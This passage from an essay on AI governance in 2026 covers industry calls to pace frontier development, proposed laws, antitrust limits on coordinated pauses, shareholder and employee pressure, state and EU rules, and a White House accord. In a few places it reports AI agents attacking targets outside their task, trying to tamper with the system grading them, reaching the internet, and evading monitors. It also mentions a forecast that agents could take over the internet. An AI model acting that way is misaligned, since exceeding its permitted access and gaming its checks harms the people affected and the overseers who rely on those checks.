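Labs would also struggle to check on each other. In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, proposed a system for deciding collectively when to slow down. They warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead," according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*.

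Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts scientists with businesses. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, and helped keep recombinant DNA research from advancing faster than their understanding of its risks. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of the 737 MAX. AI labs employ many scientists, but their losses from waiting would be more like Boeing's than the biologists'.

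### The chief executives call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Within nine hours, the leaders of three competitors had publicly agreed with him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier," a phrase AI company employees had used in an open letter in July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

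Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. First, AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to tamper with the system grading them. He thought a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he reached this forecast.

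He had opposed a pause in 2023, when he thought models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He now believed that researchers could make better use of the time and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, which means a larger p in the formula.

Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other labs. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed.

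None of the other three leaders promised to delay a particular model. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that if they didn't, their calls were a bid for "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. President Trump dismissed the calls two days after the essay appeared and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

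The labs' behaviour that autumn gave a board little reason to lower its estimate of r. OpenAI did stop training its most capable models for eleven days, but it did so because a model had reached the internet. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google had probably trained some of them before Hassabis endorsed the essay, so the releases do not prove he was insincere. But a competitor that paused in October would still have lost ground to Google.

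### Amodei's November plan

In the second part of the essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies. They would have to assess risks when they began training a new frontier model, when they began using one internally, and before they released one. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators would work inside every frontier lab. Officials could also stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of capability until its safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he did not propose specific values for these levels.

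Amodei's most novel idea is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve later ones, although safety work could continue. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next.

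A legal waiting period would address the prisoner's dilemma. No lab would have to trust its rivals to wait, because all of them would face the same delay and the same penalty for ignoring it. Each lab would also lose less by waiting, since competitors bound by the law could not use the delay to overtake it. Foreign labs outside the law could still gain ground, which is why Amodei also wants stricter controls on chip exports.

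Anthropic took some steps alone. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, while smaller research projects continued, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by then. Mynavi News reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also began a trial in which, for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model to improve future models' capabilities.

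The trial is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it hopelessly inadequate. If Claude reached extreme capabilities after six more generations, he calculates, the two-week waits would add up to only 84 days. Anthropic could reply that a longer wait by one company mostly helps its rivals, as the formula predicts when r is high. But the six-week training delay shows that the company can accept more than two weeks when it wants to.

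Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even 60 to 90 days is too little, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The article also cites AI Futures Project researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who argue that nobody can reliably tell which models will prove dangerous. If they are right, officials could approve a dangerous model and make its developer look safer than it is. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

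### The charge of self-interest

Critics from across the political spectrum noted that Anthropic was doing very well while asking everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Hot Air's conservative commentary *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) pointed to the company's valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion when it listed and argued that people close to Anthropic would end up supervising the industry.

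Il Foglio argues that a company already paying for embedded evaluators gains if the government forces its competitors to pay for them too. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The newspaper likens Amodei to both groups in the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Bootleggers and Baptists," in which preachers support a ban on alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers support it because it brings them customers.

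The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that heavy regulation would crush newcomers. But according to Diario TI, Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, so it would affect most start-ups only if they came close to the frontier. The magazine's complaint about the evaluators is harder to dismiss. It reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. It also says that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

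The content of the proposal cannot settle whether Amodei is sincere. A company afraid of catastrophe would want a rule that bound its competitors, because it would then lose less by pausing and the pause would remove more risk. A company that wanted to protect its lead might ask for the same rule. What a company gives up voluntarily and which laws its lobbyists support are better evidence.

Anthropic's training delay counts in its favour on the first test, though nobody outside the company knows how much it cost. Its record on the second test is worse. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked much of the November essay but said Anthropic had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. He expects the company to keep opposing strong laws, though he said he would love to be wrong. If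 Anthropic endorsed a bill that followed Amodei's essay, that would be good evidence against Bullock's prediction.

### Whether rivals may agree to pause

A board that decides its lab should pause only if others do faces an antitrust problem. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason," weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn some kinds without considering the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. An agreement between labs to stop training or releasing models closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

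A safety motive might not protect labs from antitrust liability if they agree to pause together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a lab's lawyers would still have to warn the board about years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

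The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers stop work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and describes four versions of the scheme. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, and the most if the labs sign an agreement with one another. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. A law requiring the pause would largely remove the risk, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

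The features that make a pause credible also make it look like a cartel. The labs would need to promise to stop, notify each other, allow inspections and punish cheating. These measures keep A and B from resuming development in the two-lab race, but each would also help prove in court that an agreement existed.

Labs have more freedom to cooperate on research than to agree on a slowdown. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, says a court would see a great difference between a promise to slow down together and a joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timetables. An existing statute partly protects joint research. In 2014 the federal competition agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests treating reports of AI incidents and model weaknesses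 the same way, but says this approach probably would not cover talks about release dates or the pace of development.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes labs' fear that working together would attract competition regulators, and notes that Anthropic had asked for guidance. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by September 2026 AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet any lab with a concern.

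Most of the competition experts on a panel assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out. Labs can already ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable letter would reassure directors, but it would not stop customers or competitors from suing.

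In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts argues that companies could probably discuss common safety standards without breaching the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, provided the standards did not make it harder for others to enter the market. An agreement on the pace of development would be legally riskier if it restricted innovation. The EU's competition chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

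A board can avoid most of this legal risk by deciding alone, publishing its reasons and leaving rivals to decide for themselves. Even public support for the same idea can bring a lawsuit. Nine days after Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis called for a slower pace, Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) reported that the agreement had already led to a lawsuit.

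## What investors, employees and governments can make a board do

Investors can press a reluctant board to pause training by calling for a vote, employees by protesting or resigning, and governments by fining or suing the company. No frontier lab has publicly stopped a training run because one of these groups demanded it. But some governments can make a lab publish its safety rules and report accidents, and the European Commission can take a model off sale.

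### How a shareholder proposal works

In the United States, anyone who has held $2,000 of a listed company's stock for three years, or $25,000 for one year, can put a proposal of up to 500 words to the annual meeting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the company to include the proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the vote. The company can leave out a proposal about its "ordinary business", which would probably include a request to stop a particular training run.

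Nearly all shareholder proposals are requests, so a board may ignore one even if it wins 90% of the vote. Shareholders can adopt binding bylaws, but in a 2008 case about the software company CA, the Delaware Supreme Court held that bylaws may regulate how a board makes decisions but may not dictate the decisions themselves. Shareholders might therefore be able to require a committee on AI risk, but they could not require a pause.

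The table shows how five AI proposals fared in 2026. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which estimates outside support by assuming that all ten-vote Class B shares were voted with the board. The official Meta percentages come from corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Meta's figures in the last column are calculated by assuming that Mark Zuckerberg cast 60% of the votes, all against. They are minimums because some other shareholders did not vote.

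| Meeting | Proposal | Votes in favour | Estimate without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June | Write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, June | Assess ways to reduce AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, June | Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Meta, May | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 25% or more |
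| Meta, May | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 16% or more |

All five proposals would almost certainly have failed even without the insiders' votes, so the founders were not blocking a majority that wanted more control over AI. None of the proposals mentioned a pause. Support for the data proposals has barely changed. The one at Alphabet got 12.3% in 2025, and an earlier one at Meta got 9.93%, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

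Outside investors disagree with the founders much more about voting power. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote got 31% of the vote, or about 96% excluding Class B shares. Meta doesn't publish its results by share class. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* describes a proposal asking it to do so. The proposal got 20.1%, so at least half of the votes other than Zuckerberg's probably supported it.

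The Alphabet proposal on AI oversight came from a Canadian church pension plan. Its backers complained that in October 2025 the company had removed civil and human rights from the formal duties of two board committees. Alphabet (2026) replied that the whole board oversees AI and that its new Risk and Compliance Committee considers AI risks "as needed". Alphabet had promised to create that committee as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit. It did so in October 2025, and the committee met once that year. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with prompting Alphabet to create the committee before the vote, but the proposal was itself a response to changes made the same month the committee was created.

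If a shareholder proposal gets less than 5% of the vote, SEC rules let the company exclude similar ones for three years. The threshold rises to 15% after a second vote and 25% after a third. The church pension plan's proposal got less than 5%.

Even very large investors have few votes at a company like Alphabet. Nolan (2026) reports in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that a coalition managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. The ballot proposal closest to this request, about gaps in how Alphabet handles customers' data, got 6% of the vote. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside shareholder, had 2.5% of the voting power.

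Microsoft has no founder with a block of votes. In December 2024, about 36% of its shareholder votes supported a proposal for a report on the risks of how it obtains AI training data, which is close to the estimate for Alphabet's data proposal without insiders' votes. A year later, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a human rights proposal that Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported. Amazon's shareholders also rejected AI proposals in 2024 and 2025. At these two companies, a proposal about dangerous models could pass if the big index funds started supporting such proposals.

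Recent rule changes have made it harder to bring a shareholder proposal to a vote. In February 2025 SEC staff told companies that they could exclude more proposals on social issues, unless the issue was significant to the company. In November they announced that they would stop ruling on most disputes over exclusion until the following autumn, so a company could exclude a proposal on its own judgement and risk a lawsuit. President Trump then ordered the SEC to consider rewriting or withdrawing the rule on shareholder proposals. SpaceX's shareholders face even tighter limits under Texas law.

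### How Meta came to settle over child safety

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, resisted warnings about child safety for years. According to court filings unsealed in 2023, he rejected his staff's plan to ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, writing in 2020 that there was demand for them and that he had seen no data showing harm. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave journalists and the SEC internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls.

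Shareholders repeatedly proposed that Meta report on child safety. Backers quoted in PRI's *Incorporate Child Safety in Senior Executive Compensation Program at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* say these proposals won up to 60% of the independent vote, but Zuckerberg's shares were enough to defeat them. In May 2026 investors voted on a milder-sounding proposal, which asked Meta to study whether it could link executives' pay to child safety. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) urged them to support it, but it got 3.4% of the vote. Even excluding Zuckerberg's votes, support was far below 60%, perhaps because many investors dislike outsiders designing executives' pay.

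Three months later Meta agreed to much larger changes, because states were suing it. A coalition of 29 attorneys general sued in 2023, and 52 eventually took part. They alleged that Meta knew its apps could harm children and hid the risks, which Meta denied. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that the company settled in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, subject to the court's approval. Juries in New Mexico and California had already ruled against Meta that year.

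Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default, block night-time use unless a parent allows it, and accept an independent auditor who can speak directly to the attorneys general. It must also ban cosmetic surgery filters for minors, which Zuckerberg declined to do years earlier. But Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* points out that teenagers will still see the feed designed to hold their attention unless they opt out.

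The payments are small relative to Meta's revenue. About $12.7 billion is certain, spread over ten years. Each year's payment equals about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026). The court-backed rules and the auditor probably matter more than the money.

Meta will make further payments if YouTube, TikTok and Snap take similar steps, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), which gives a slightly lower total than Meta did. The default daily limit would then fall from two hours to one. A regulator could design a pause in the same way, for example by requiring one lab to stop for a month and extending that to three months if its rivals stopped too, so that the lab would give up less while acting alone.

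The states succeeded where shareholders had failed, but their settlement came almost five years after Haugen's disclosures. By then prosecutors could show juries what had happened to children. A lab's directors may have to decide about a dangerous model before anyone has been hurt, and a lawsuit would be useless after an irreversible catastrophe.

### What employees can achieve

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and wrote that every company faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of that research.

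The employees who signed the open letter wanted mechanisms ready for a future slowdown, thezvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They did not ask any company to pause, and they did not threaten to stop work. This limited request made the letter easier to sign for people who disagreed about the danger. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

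Many of the signatories were managers, including Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI lab. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. The letter is good evidence that people close to the technology are worried, but it does not show that employees can move a reluctant board. Some signatories were in a position to slow their own labs but thought competition prevented them from doing so.

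Google's military work is a better test of employee influence, because staff asked for something their employer did not want to give. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins over a contract with Israel, and in February 2025 it dropped its weapons promise.

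That spring the Financial Times reported that around 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the broken promise. Staff protested again over the April 2026 agreement on the Pentagon's use of Gemini, but Google went ahead. Maven was a small contract, and Google badly needed to keep its AI researchers at the time. By 2026 military AI was a much larger business, and competitors were ready to take the work.

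Joining a union would not give DeepMind's staff a vote on training runs. A British employer that has to recognise a union must bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The law protects strikes mainly when they concern employment matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. Engineers who went on strike purely because they thought a model endangered the public might not be protected.

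Resignations deprive a company of skills and attract publicity, but the company can usually carry on. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and kept releasing models. The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI soon abandoned those terms, which were embarrassing and cost little to give up, whereas a long pause would be very expensive.

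Staff can also push against a pause, as the 2023 revolt at OpenAI suggests. Even researchers with no shares to protect may not want to stop working with the most capable models for six months.

Employees who know about a danger may be more useful as witnesses. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate it. It also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and to share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A tester whose manager had described 3 failures in 200 trials as "rare" might use this process to inform the board. But the tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial, and the board might not see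 the report until after the training run had finished.

### What California, New York and Europe require

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how their developers can comply.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
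|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
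| Power to stop a model | None stated | None stated | European Commission can restrict or withdraw it in the EU |

California's strictest duties apply to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer must describe how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reviews safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that staff follow these rules. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use.

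Each company still chooses its own thresholds. If a company writes that it will stop training when a model passes a certain test but keeps training anyway, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

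A $1 million fine alone would not deter a large company. Alphabet, with revenue of $403 billion in 2025, takes in that much about every 78 seconds. A legal finding against the company could hurt more, because directors who knowingly let the company break a safety law would lose much of their protection in a Delaware lawsuit.

New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

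The European code is the most specific about who must be responsible for risk. A company that signs it must decide who manages each systemic risk, who advises on and monitors it, who independently checks that work, and which board committee or similar body oversees it all. The company also promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. That is close to a promise to pause, though the company itself makes the judgement. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the AI Act.

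Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and, in serious cases, to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. This is the clearest power to halt a release in any of the three systems, but it does not clearly extend to a training run in Texas, and a company could keep using the model internally in America.

These duties mostly fall on the company that develops the model, which may not be the parent. California counts the whole group's revenue when deciding who is a large developer, so a parent cannot escape the rules by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. But the anonymous reports go to the developer's own directors. At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whose labs are divisions, the reports go to the listed company's directors. If the legal developer is a subsidiary, they could stop at a board that the parent chose, because the law does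 not expressly require anyone to pass them on to the parent.

The federal government has meanwhile tried to weaken state rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with conflicting rules (Edwards, 2026, *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lab has to follow SB 53 unless a court or Congress blocks it.

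### The White House accord

Trump's approach to AI safety has relied on voluntary promises. In a June 2026 order, he asked developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order expressly creates no power to license or approve models, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

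On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board is to receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

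The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*), and it created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It does not expressly allow the auditor or the committee to stop a training run, and no test result automatically leads to a halt.

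Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and set deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about directors is weaker, because each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same January date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

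Even so, Sundar Pichai had now committed Google to much the same measure that Alphabet's board had described to shareholders in the spring as unnecessary. Alphabet could satisfy the accord by assigning the work to its existing risk committee. The change could be larger at SpaceX, which named no committee for AI safety when it went public.

The accord could also have legal effects that its signatories did not intend. If an outside auditor tells a board committee that a model keeps evading its monitors, the directors can no longer say nobody warned them. Shareholders could cite that report as a red flag in a lawsuit over the directors' duty of oversight. A company that advertised its audits and then ignored them might face claims that it had misled investors or customers.

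### Whether law should do what boards cannot

The case for binding rules is that a law would bind controlling shareholders and competitors, whom boards cannot control, as well as directors. Directors would then no longer have to justify a pause to investors. The companies that signed the accord accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

At Meta, shareholder votes and internal warnings achieved much less than states with the power to sue. But California, New York and the White House have so far mostly asked for documents, reports and audits. To halt a dangerous training run, a government would need a power like the one in Amodei's proposed law, which would let officials block training.

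One objection, which critics also raised against Amodei's plan, is that such rules help the largest companies, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. If a safety and audit team cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of the revenue of a developer at California's $500 million threshold, but about 0.005% of Alphabet's. The thresholds protect small start-ups, so the burden would fall mainly on medium-sized companies trying to reach the frontier. The objection is reasonable when applied to expensive licensing, but weaker against a duty to publish a safety framework and report accidents.

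Trump and his advisers have worried more about China. In a December 2025 order, he declared that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to The American Conservative's *Trump Signs Order to Create National AI Policy*. He postponed the 2026 testing order because he feared it would reduce the country's lead. The strength of this objection also depends on what the rules require. Thirty days of testing before a release would reduce that lead only slightly, particularly if training continued, but a compulsory year-long halt could eliminate most of it if China made no matching commitment.

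Governments could also misuse a power to halt model development. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* that an administration could use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. He was criticising a secretive testing process, but his point applies even more strongly to that power. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by specifying what evidence officials need and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. They would also have to decide whether training could continue during an appeal.
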